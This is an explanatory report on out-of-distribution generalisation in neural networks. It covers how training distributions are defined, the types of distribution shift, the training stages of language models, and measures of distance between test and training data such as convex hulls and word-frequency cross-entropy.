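# Out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks: what counts as a distribution and how the weights encode it

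## What a data distribution is and what a network takes from it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on data unlike its training data. This report is about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers set by training on examples. Networks tend to do well on new examples similar to those they were trained on. Their performance on other kinds of examples is much harder to predict, which matters because the data a network is used on seldom matches its training data for long.

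*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the term with a translation program that learned from United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an in-distribution problem. Any other generalisation problem is defined as out of distribution (OOD). The definition therefore depends entirely on what "training distribution" means, and that term is less definite than it sounds.

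For example, a network might take a photograph as input and output "cat" or "dog". The standard data for this task come from Petfinder.com, a site that finds homes for pets. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, Petfinder supplied over three million pictures, which people at thousands of American animal shelters had sorted by hand.

### Distributions, samples and support

A distribution is a rule that gives every possible example a probability. For the classifier, an example is a photo x paired with its label y, and the distribution is p(x, y). It equals p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how common the photo is and p(y | x) is how likely each label is given that photo.

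No table could list these probabilities. Even a photo of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has about 10 to the power 29,592 possible forms. Statisticians therefore usually treat such inputs as continuous and work with a density, a function that gives a probability when added up over a region of possible photos. The density is high for photos of tabbies on sofas. The support of a distribution is the set of examples with non-zero probability or density, so a cartoon cat is outside the support of "shelter photographs".

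A dataset is a finite sample from a distribution. It is good evidence that the examples in it belong to the distribution's support, but it gives little evidence about what lies outside. Three million photos will almost certainly not include an example with a probability of one in a trillion, so the absence of an example doesn't show that its probability is zero.

### What training does with the sample

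A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The classifier multiplies and adds pixel values according to its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each label, q(y | x). Training compares that output with the true label using a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. For a photo of a cat, the loss is 0.11 if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss over a batch of photos, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

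Suppose the supply of photos were endless. The average loss would then be

average over x from p(x) of [ H(p(y | x)) + KL(p(y | x), q(y | x)) ].

The first term, the entropy H, measures how uncertain the label is even to a perfect predictor, and it does not depend on the weights. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two agree. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network towards the true p(y | x). But the loss weights each photo by p(x), so the network's output on a photo outside the support, where p(x) is zero, has no effect on the loss.

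Language models train on the same loss. They learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Suppose "The vet examined the" continues with "cat" 60% of the time in the training text and "dog" 40%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 at that point, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.98. The loss is lowest when the model matches the conditional distribution, so putting too much probability on the likelier word increases the loss. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on, so a model that got every conditional right would have the entire distribution over text. The cat-and-dog classifier only has to predict the label for a given photo, and its loss doesn't measure whether it has learned which photos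 are common.

### The assumption of one distribution

Most guarantees in machine learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution and that no draw influences another. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

The assumption makes it possible to estimate ε, the classifier's error rate over the whole distribution, from n photos that played no part in training. The classifier gets each photo wrong independently with probability ε, so the share it gets wrong varies around ε with a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, whatever the photos show and however the network works inside. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning works out the sample sizes in *Generalization in Classification*. With 2,500 test photos, one standard deviation is at most one percentage point. With 10,000, the estimate falls within a point of the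 true rate with about 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, requires roughly 15,000.

The classifier must be fixed before the test, because researchers who choose between twenty classifiers on one test set may well pick one that was merely lucky. More importantly here, ε is the error on one distribution and carries no information about others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy men was hard to get, so the company took it from university students. The two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, so it was easy to separate them with near-perfect accuracy. A test set held back from the same samples would have confirmed that accuracy, but it would not have held for real patients.

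### Three kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data a model receives later. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of p(x, y) has changed. The example below uses invented figures and reduces each photo to one fact, whether it was taken indoors or outdoors.

| Photo and label | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
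|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, cat | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Indoors, dog | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Outdoors, cat | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Outdoors, dog | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Error of the rule "indoors means cat, outdoors means dog" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lowest error any rule could reach | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, if nine in ten photos are now taken indoors but an indoor photo still shows a cat 80% of the time, the old prediction rule is still the best one.

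Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. In this example, dogs go from half the photos to nine tenths. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes use the same change to show that proportions can change while the support does not. Cats are indoors as often as before, but there are now so many more dogs that an indoor photo shows a cat only 31% of the time. The old rule's error rate stays the same because the figures are symmetrical, but it is no longer the best rule, because always answering "dog" would be wrong half as often.

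Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same, as when somebody swaps the two labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that a person with only the new, unlabelled photos could not distinguish this case from no shift at all. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) rates concept shift as perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a classifier estimates.

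The scheme works less well when the training and test distributions have different supports. Training on photographs and testing on cartoons is conventionally classed as covariate shift. The standard correction multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability, but a cartoon's training probability is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The definition of covariate shift is also a problem, because it requires p(y | x) to stay the same, which has no clear meaning for an x that never occurred in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes this objection and offers definitions that compare the labels of different inputs, so they still work when the supports differ. The three names are useful for stating what someone assumes to be constant, but they don't show that the assumption is true.

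### One dataset, many distributions

The discussion so far takes p as given, but the data don't determine p. The three million Petfinder images could be a sample from the distribution of all photos, of photos on one website, or of photos of animals in American shelters. If the shelters only took pictures in daylight, the images could also be a sample from the distribution of photos taken by day. These distributions have different supports, so a cat photographed at night is in distribution under the first and out of distribution under the last. The pixels alone can't show which distribution is the right one, because that depends on which photos could have entered the collection but didn't.

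Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that a true distribution exists. In one of their examples, a lender has records of millions of people, three of whom share a certain very favourable profile. Two of the three defaulted. If the "true" distribution is the record of the whole population, the probability of default for that profile is two thirds, and no sensible lender would want a model to learn that. The figure may also change completely if the population covers 20 years instead of 10. They propose to start from a fixed, finite set of cases, draw some for training without replacement, and bound the proportion of possible draws in which the training error is far from the error on the remaining cases. The bound looks much like the classical one but needs no underlying distribution. In a later version, *The Costs of Pretending That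 There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), they call the rhetoric of true distributions harmful in social settings.

The critics accept the idealisation for stable things such as gambling devices, and pet photographs are probably less stable than dice but more stable than debtors. Despite the criticism, "distribution" is still usable as shorthand for a population, as long as someone specifies which population.

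Large collections of web photos differ from one another, so one can't be assumed to stand in for photos in general. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) took a million images from each of three big web collections and trained a network to tell which collection an image came from. On new images it was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. When they split a single collection at random and gave the parts different names, the network could only memorise the images, and it failed at that as their number grew, as one would expect for samples from one distribution.

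Researchers dispute what the network had picked up. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the collections differ in the original size of their images, and that shrinking images to a common size leaves faint traces. Networks could identify the source of even computer-generated images with no meaningful content. Human experts had managed only 45.4% on the original task. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content without using the source labels, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because such grouping follows whatever varies most between images and could miss a smaller but real difference in content. The traces still count as a difference between distributions, because a classifier can use them whether or not a person would care about them.

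### Many rules for the same data

Even when the distribution is specified, the same examples fit many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in 1946. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

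Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word less natural than "green", because whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary we start with. The entry *Nelson Goodman* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so their form doesn't show which is natural. Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replied that only the argument from symmetry was new, and that its dependence on perfect symmetry defeats it. Even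 if Norton is right, the older point that a past pattern can continue in many ways remains true, and it is enough to cause problems for a classifier.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) applies the riddle to classifying photos of cats and dogs. In its example, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. One rule labels each photo by the animal in it. A second rule gives the same label when the pixel is red and the opposite label when it is yellow. Both rules have zero training error, and a network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. The guarantees of classical learning theory don't favour either rule, because they assume that the pixel is red in the test photos too. The problem isn't limited to this pixel, since any ten photos outside the training set can be labelled in 1,024 ways, all compatible with a perfect training score.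 Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that favours rules that depend on few features.

We don't expect a real network to flip its answers over one pixel, because its design and training procedure make it prefer some rules over others. These preferences are not always the ones its makers intended. For example, some image classifiers have used the water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines whether this is a failure of the learning algorithm or the best inference that the training photos support. If an ideal learner would make the same mistake, a better algorithm will not help, and fixing it requires other data or explicit assumptions.

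A low loss does not show which rule a network has learned or how much of the distribution it has absorbed. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) remark in *You Are What You Eat* that no one believes an image network learns the precise distribution of its training images, and that many settings of the weights can reach the same loss while differing in other respects. Anyone who claims that a network generalises out of distribution therefore needs to say which distribution they mean and what the weights encode from it.

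## Saying which distribution a claim of generalisation refers to

The usual definition of out-of-distribution data is too broad, because any difference from the training distribution counts. Suppose half of the shelter photos in training show cats, and a year later the share is 51%. The new photos are out of distribution by this definition, and so are chest X-rays. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the definition because it can lead people to think they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when their progress is limited to certain cases. They instead distinguish between transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

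### Four types of out-of-distribution data

In their ordinary sense, the four names describe four different tests of the cat-and-dog classifier. A transformed distribution comes from changing the training examples in a known way, such as blurring every shelter photo. Blurring a photo doesn't change its correct label. A related distribution comes from a different source that has something in common with the training source, such as photos that Japanese owners took of their pets. The correct labels are still "cat" and "dog", but nobody can write down the operation that turns the shelter photos into the owners' photos.

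A complement distribution contains what the training distribution leaves out. For this classifier, that includes foxes, ducks and houses, so neither of its two answers is right. A synthetic distribution is built by a researcher, for example from computer-drawn cats with poodle fur. The researcher controls exactly what differs from the training data, but the result may not resemble anything the classifier will receive in use.

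We want the network to generalise to the blurred cats and the Japanese pets, but to detect that the foxes are unfamiliar and decline to answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that detection has become a popular alternative to generalising to natural shifts, such as images from another hospital or speech in another accent. A system that rejected every blurred cat would do well at detection but be useless for classifying them. Even at detection, existing systems reliably catch only the kinds of unexpected input that their designers prepared them for, according to *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023).

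For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift, roughly a change of style or setting, from semantic shift, a change in the meaning that matters for the task. It uses 14 pairs of English datasets to compare detectors based on a classifier's confidence in its answer with detectors based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. The two kinds of detector behaved differently on the two kinds of shift, so a ranking of detectors depends on which shift the test contains.

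Sometimes the test data are not the type the researchers intended. *In or Out?* examines the datasets that researchers use to test out-of-distribution detectors for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In some of these supposedly out-of-distribution datasets, more than half of the images contain an object from one of the training classes, so a detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong.

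### Levels of description

Whether an example counts as new also depends on how finely we describe it. If a training set of cat and dog photos has no beagles, a beagle is in distribution when we describe the photos by species and out of distribution when we describe them by breed. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts foxes and houses as out of distribution for a cat-and-dog classifier, along with any breed of cat or dog missing from the training set. It calls out-of-distribution examples "near" if they are easy to confuse with the training data and "far" if they are easy to detect.

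The most literal description is the raw input, here the pixels, which is what the network receives and requires no judgement about what matters. But almost every new photo has different pixels from every training photo, so novelty in this sense is normal. Differences that people would ignore, such as the traces of resizing that revealed the source of web images, count as much as any others.

A second option is to describe each photo by underlying factors such as species, background and lighting. A photo may then show familiar values of each factor in a new combination. *Synbols* (2020), a tool for generating synthetic images, can produce such cases by leaving large holes in the joint distribution of two factors, such as size and rotation, while keeping each factor's distribution comparable between training and test. It can also hold back part of a single factor's range from training. When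 that factor was rotation, every architecture tested was at least five percentage points less accurate than on an ordinary test.

One can also define a distribution over tasks. Sorting the shelter photos by age instead of species would be a new task on familiar inputs. Distributions over tasks matter when a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, as a later section explains.

Finally, a researcher can describe the process that generates the data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains how to do this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An environment variable has arrows to the inputs and the label, and one component of the input is invariant across environments. For the pet photos, the environment could be the shelter, which affects the background and the light but not the anatomy that makes an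 animal a cat. One graph yields a family of distributions, which can include those of shelters that supplied no training photos. This description is the most useful for predicting generalisation because it specifies what stays the same. It also needs the strongest assumptions, since the photos alone don't reveal the graph.

### Language models have several training distributions

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They then usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and afterwards apply reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that score highly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, treat each stage as a separate distribution. They define an input as out of distribution for a stage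 if it is unlikely under that stage's data in some specified sense, such as having a probability below a threshold. An input is out of distribution for the model if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters to the task.

Their example is a programming request in an unusual format. The pretraining text may contain plenty of similar material while the instruction data contain none. If the model fails, it probably has the knowledge but doesn't recognise what the user wants, so more programming text would be the wrong remedy.

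Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that the stages also change what a model's output probabilities mean. They illustrate this with a biased coin, for example one that lands heads 60% of the time. After pretraining, a model should complete "The coin landed on" with the frequencies of its training text, where "heads" may be more common for reasons unrelated to this coin. Wagner and Abend call these frequencies the completion distribution. The event distribution is the coin's actual 60/40 split. Someone guessing each toss should always say heads, which is right 60% of the time, because saying heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest would be right only 52% of the time. The response distribution of a model meant to give correct answers should therefore give heads a probability of 1.

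Pretraining trains a model to match the completion distribution. Fine-tuning on instructions moves the model towards a different distribution, because developers select helpful responses and leave out most of what people write on the web. Reinforcement learning moves it further from the completion distribution. A model that only maximised its reward would always give the highest-scoring response, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started from.

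The prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often it follows those words in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided it is the most frequent continuation.

Several research teams found that instruction tuning makes a model's output probabilities a worse guide to how often it is right. Wagner and Abend find this unsurprising because a model that answers questions should put most of its probability on the best answer even when it is unsure. Their argument is about ideal models and doesn't measure how far real models move at each stage. It also assumes that the pretraining text comes from one stable distribution, which they admit is probably an oversimplification. Still, it shows why one can't judge what a chatbot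 learned from the web by comparing its output probabilities with word frequencies there.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) defines the distribution of a language-model test by its prompts, their format and the scoring rule, so a claim of generalisation should also specify all three. For example, if the answer key has "cat" and a model answers "It's a cat", the answer fails when the score requires an exact match but passes when a person grades it. A drop in score between two tests may therefore come from a difference in grading, with no change in what the model can do.

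### Whether anything is outside web-scale data

*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how pretraining works, argues that for large models it is enough to study subpopulation shift, where the test data stay within the support of the training distribution and only the proportions change. Zhai's reasons are that the pretraining set is so large that it very likely contains any given test example, and that developers normally fine-tune a model on a new domain before using it there.

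The first reason is more convincing for topics and common kinds of task than for individual prompts. Web text covers most of what people ask about, but a prompt of a hundred words has very likely never occurred before, and Zhai's own example of the problem is a language model's response to prompts it has never seen. Such a prompt is still in the support if web text had some tiny probability of containing it, but that is true of almost any string, and a string can be in the support without being in the dataset. The second reason is weaker for general chatbots, because users bring new kinds of request without any fine-tuning beforehand.

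The problem is hard even if only the proportions change. Zhai concludes that good generalisation under distribution shift is extremely hard to achieve, and that giving more weight to rare examples in training usually doesn't work as expected.

Another view is that the boundary is too ill-defined to settle the matter. Song, Xu and Zhong, in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), write that a mathematical characterisation of out-of-distribution data for natural language remains elusive. Zhilin Zhao points out a more practical problem, that the training mixture is usually opaque, so outsiders can't tell which distributions it covers. A model may look robust only because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Developers could solve this second problem by publishing the data, but there would still be no agreed definition. Even with a vague boundary, many cases fall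 clearly on one side or the other, such as a question about an event that happened after training ended.

Wang and colleagues use such questions to argue that the boundary is real and that for some inputs no practical adjustment of the weights will help, because neither the weights nor the data available when the model is in use contain the answer. They say the same of tasks that need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. They propose an agent, meaning a system that diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between several responses, can use outside resources such as a search engine or calculator, and checks the result.

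The argument works for missing facts, at least until someone retrains the model on newer text. It is weaker for arithmetic, where it relies on past failures of neural networks and on theoretical limits that only suggest the conclusion. Wang and colleagues also concede that agents introduce new errors, for instance when a search returns the wrong document. Their formal result, that outside resources extend what a system can handle, is true almost by definition, as they acknowledge.

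An agent's success also depends on its tools, so a claim about that success is not a claim about what the network's weights contain. When a chatbot looks up yesterday's election result, for example, it answers a question that the network alone could not. The network only has to read a document and summarise it, which is a familiar task.

### Reasoning in a small, controlled world

Most of this is hard to test on commercial models because their training data is secret. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem by training language models from scratch on data they generated themselves. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

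Each example gives a string of letters and operations to perform on it. The operation "rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model must write the result of each step. The table gives an example of each condition and the share of test problems on which the whole response was correct.

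| Condition | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | rotate + rotate | rotate + rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate + rotate, rotate + shift, shift + rotate | shift + shift | 0.01% |
| One new operation | rotate + rotate | rotate + shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | rotate + rotate | shift + shift | 0% |

The model had never seen a shift, and nothing in its training data explained what the name meant, so the zeros in the last two rows are not evidence of poor reasoning. A person in the same position would fail too. The new combination is a fairer test because both operations occurred in training. On that test, the model wrote the intermediate steps correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong.

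In a different test, models trained on one order of the two operations were given problems that used the opposite order. The models wrote the steps for the order they had been trained on, so every set of steps was wrong. Every answer was still right because both orders give the same result. For example, both turn APPLE into CCYRN.

Changes of length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number. When Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt, insertions hurt performance most, and changes to the letters or operations hurt it more than changes to the surrounding words.

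"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. It supports this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on test loss, which rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. But a high upper bound allows for failure without predicting it. The failures also look less deep in light of the paper's fine-tuning experiment, where models quickly learned to handle the unseen operations when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples came from them.

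The blogger Sean Goedecke criticised the study and described its model as small, with about 600,000 weights. The experiments now include models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned versions of two general models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. The patterns were similar across all of these models, so small size alone doesn't explain the result.

Breadth of training is a more serious difference. A model with 3 billion weights trained only on letter puzzles has had no chance to learn that operations can be recombined in general. The two general models had that chance, but they answered at random until the researchers fine-tuned them on the puzzles, so their scores may mainly reflect that narrow training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test is from a commercial model's pretraining data. Their study is good evidence that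 practice on a narrow set of worked examples can fail to teach a general procedure, but weak evidence about reasoning in models with broad training.

### Was an AI proof out of distribution?

In 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. In a typical case, a language model trains on the mathematical literature, goes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and then writes a correct proof of a famous conjecture. Whether this proof counts as out-of-distribution generalisation depends on how one describes the distribution.

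| Description | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question | In | Many papers state the conjecture |
| Text of the proof | New | Nobody had written it, but the same is true of most pages of text |
| Underlying factors | In separately, out together | The literature contains the definitions and most of the techniques, but not this combination |
| Task | Either | Proving a given statement is familiar, while proving one that has defeated every expert is not |
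| Generating process | Either | The proof follows the same rules of logic as other proofs, but no mathematician wrote it |
| Pretraining stage | Out | Papers that state the conjecture go on to say that it is open |
| Reinforcement-learning stage | In for format and scoring, out for difficulty | The model has practised writing proofs, but on problems that it could sometimes solve |

A model that perfectly reproduced the completion distribution in the pretraining row would respond to the conjecture by saying that nobody has proved it. The model that proved the conjecture had to depart from what usually follows it in the pretraining text. The later training stages encourage this because they reward correct answers rather than likely continuations.

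The factors row could also change if the proof depends on a construction unlike anything in the literature, because then one of the proof's parts would be new as well as their combination. Only a mathematician who knows the field can judge this, and experts may disagree about how much an idea owes to earlier ones.

How the system found the proof also matters. If many copies of the model made thousands of attempts and a proof checker discarded the failures, the success should be credited to the whole system, and the network may have given the correct proof a very low probability. The proof is still correct, but a single success doesn't give a success rate. A developer who proved the only conjecture they tried has different evidence from one who tried five hundred and published the one that worked. To estimate how well a system generalises to open problems, someone would have to choose a list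 of them in advance and report every result.

### What a claim has to specify

Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating the scope of the shift they consider. At a minimum, a claim should specify the training population and stage, the test population, the level at which the two differ, and what is supposed to stay the same. The range of test populations needs a limit, because a claim that a model generalises to every possible shift can't be true. Zhilin Zhao points out that the possibilities would include environments with arbitrary labels, which no model could predict.

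The claim "the classifier generalises out of distribution" is too vague to test. A better version would be that a classifier trained on daytime photos from American shelters has an error rate below 5% on night-time photos of the same breeds from the same shelters. This describes a related distribution with one main factor changed, and a few thousand labelled photos could show the claim to be false. It does not cover foxes, cartoons or Japanese pets.

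A claim about a language model needs more detail. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on two-step letter puzzles and then solves 90% of puzzles that combine the same operations in ways missing from the fine-tuning data. The prompt format is the same, scoring is by exact match, and the model has no tools. If the developer hasn't published the pretraining data, outsiders can't check whether it included such puzzles. The claim then holds only relative to the fine-tuning data, and the 90% may partly reflect training on such puzzles during pretraining.

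## Measuring how far a test lies from the training data

Night-time photos of shelter cats are presumably closer to daytime photos than cartoons are, but checking this requires a way to measure distance. Researchers have used geometry, word counts, the most similar training example and the network's internal activity. For each of these measures, a model makes more mistakes as the distance grows only under certain conditions. Even with a good measure, proving that a particular difference is harmless requires assumptions about the task.

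### The convex hull

Suppose we describe each training photo by two numbers, its brightness and its sharpness, and plot the photos as points on paper. Their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. In any number of dimensions, the hull consists of all weighted averages of the training points x₁ to x_N:

x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N, where no a is negative and they add up to 1.

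Under a common definition, a model interpolates when the new point is inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it is outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

A point is outside the convex hull of the training data whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates is more extreme than the same sum for every training point. A photo with thousands of pixel values has an enormous number of such sums, such as the brightness of the cat's left ear minus that of the sofa, and it is outside the hull if even one of them is more extreme than in every training photo. Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, when d is large, a new point is almost certainly outside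 the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points and almost certainly inside if there are more. This threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues represented each image by a random selection of the 512 numbers that a network pretrained on ImageNet computes for it. With 10 numbers per image, 90% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull of its training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

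These were ordinary test images, so an image can be outside the hull without being out of distribution. A new photo from the same shelters and a chest X-ray are both outside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, which is hard to dispute. They also conclude that today's models extrapolate, but this is true only under their definition and doesn't show that a network trained on photographs can handle cartoons.

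A point's distance from the hull may be more informative. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured this by finding, for each test image, the closest weighted average of training images. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, every test image was outside the hull, and the farthest was about 3,500 units away. Pairs of training images are 4,838 units apart on average and 13,621 at most. Yousefzadeh calls this a moderate degree of extrapolation and notes that random points would be much farther from the hull.

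Critics object that pixels are the wrong space for the question. Images can lie on a curved surface in pixel space, so one image can be between two others along that surface without being on the straight line that joins them. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for a similar surface inside image classifiers by training a second network to compress the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few and then rebuild them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

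Balestriero and colleagues had warned against this kind of evidence. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but all eight standard methods they used to reduce high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions lost this information. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) also argues that test images stay outside the hull in the features that trained models extract. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is less arbitrary than a flattened cube because it keeps what the classifier needs. Still, the hull of tens of thousands of points in four dimensions will contain almost any image, which makes the test no more useful than one that nearly every image fails.

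More useful evidence comes from a version with 16 numbers, where about half of the test images were inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier would be right, but hull membership did not do so reliably. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had described how this could happen, because a point just outside the hull may have close neighbours while one inside may be in a sparse region. The paper still predicts that points outside will be harder in most practical cases.

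### Word frequencies

For text, the simplest approach is to compare how often each word occurs in the training and test data. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, did this with the cross-entropy

H(P_test, P_train) = − Σ P_test(w) log P_train(w) = H(P_test) + KL(P_test, P_train),

where the sum runs over all words w, and P(w) is the share of a text that consists of that word. A word that makes up 1% of the benchmark adds 0.046 to the total if it also makes up 1% of the training text, and 0.069 if it makes up only 0.1%. The entropy H(P_test) depends on the benchmark alone. For a given benchmark, the training text with the lowest cross-entropy is therefore the one with the smallest divergence.

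They trained language models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion weights on samples of 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens. The samples came from four collections of web text: DCLM, C4, OpenWebText and FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks without worked examples. The table shows results for the 1.33-billion-weight model after 26 billion tokens. ARC Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

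| Training text | ARC Easy: cross-entropy | ARC Easy: score | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.87% | 11.20 | 40.21% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.17% | 11.06 | 40.75% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.55% | 11.04 | 41.29% |

FineWeb-Edu is the closest training set to ARC Easy, and training on it gives the best score there. On HellaSwag, C4 is closer than FineWeb-Edu and gives a better score, so better text in general doesn't fully explain FineWeb-Edu's result on ARC Easy. But the reversal is small. The best and worst HellaSwag scores are about one point apart, compared with eleven on ARC Easy.

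Results from the largest model gave more support, because on eight benchmarks the order of the three collections by closeness matched their order by score. Each match had a one in six chance of happening by luck, so eight matches are good evidence, although several of these benchmarks test academic knowledge and so aren't independent. In the cases broken down in detail, all three collections contained over 99.9% of the benchmark words, so the differences came from how common the words were. Drawing five new samples from each collection barely changed the scores.

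Chung and Kim conclude that many standard benchmarks are only weakly out of distribution. But their measure uses only word frequencies, so it misses much else, such as word order. Shuffling all the words in a training text would leave the cross-entropy unchanged, but a model could no longer learn grammar from the text. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the model trained on the closest text, DCLM (cross-entropy 12.42), scored worst (61.0%), while the model trained on the farthest, FineWeb-Edu (12.87), scored best (80.9%). The measure also failed to explain results on mathematical problems and in other languages.

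The cross-entropy also doesn't account for the amount of data. When the sample of FineWeb-Edu grew from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, the smallest model's score on ARC Easy rose from 57.0% to 62.4%, but the cross-entropy stayed at 11.19.

It is also unclear whether the words themselves cause the better scores, because a collection with many pages about school science contains both the vocabulary of ARC Easy and the facts it tests. Chung and Kim suggest adding artificial text rich in a benchmark's rarer words, and expect this to raise scores. Adding text that has the words but not the facts could separate the two explanations.

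In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the training data of three language models with the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests. One measure was the KL divergence between the frequencies of token pairs. For Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between this divergence and the score was −0.06, where −1 would mean that closer tasks always had higher scores. The strongest correlation for any model was −0.67, but none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

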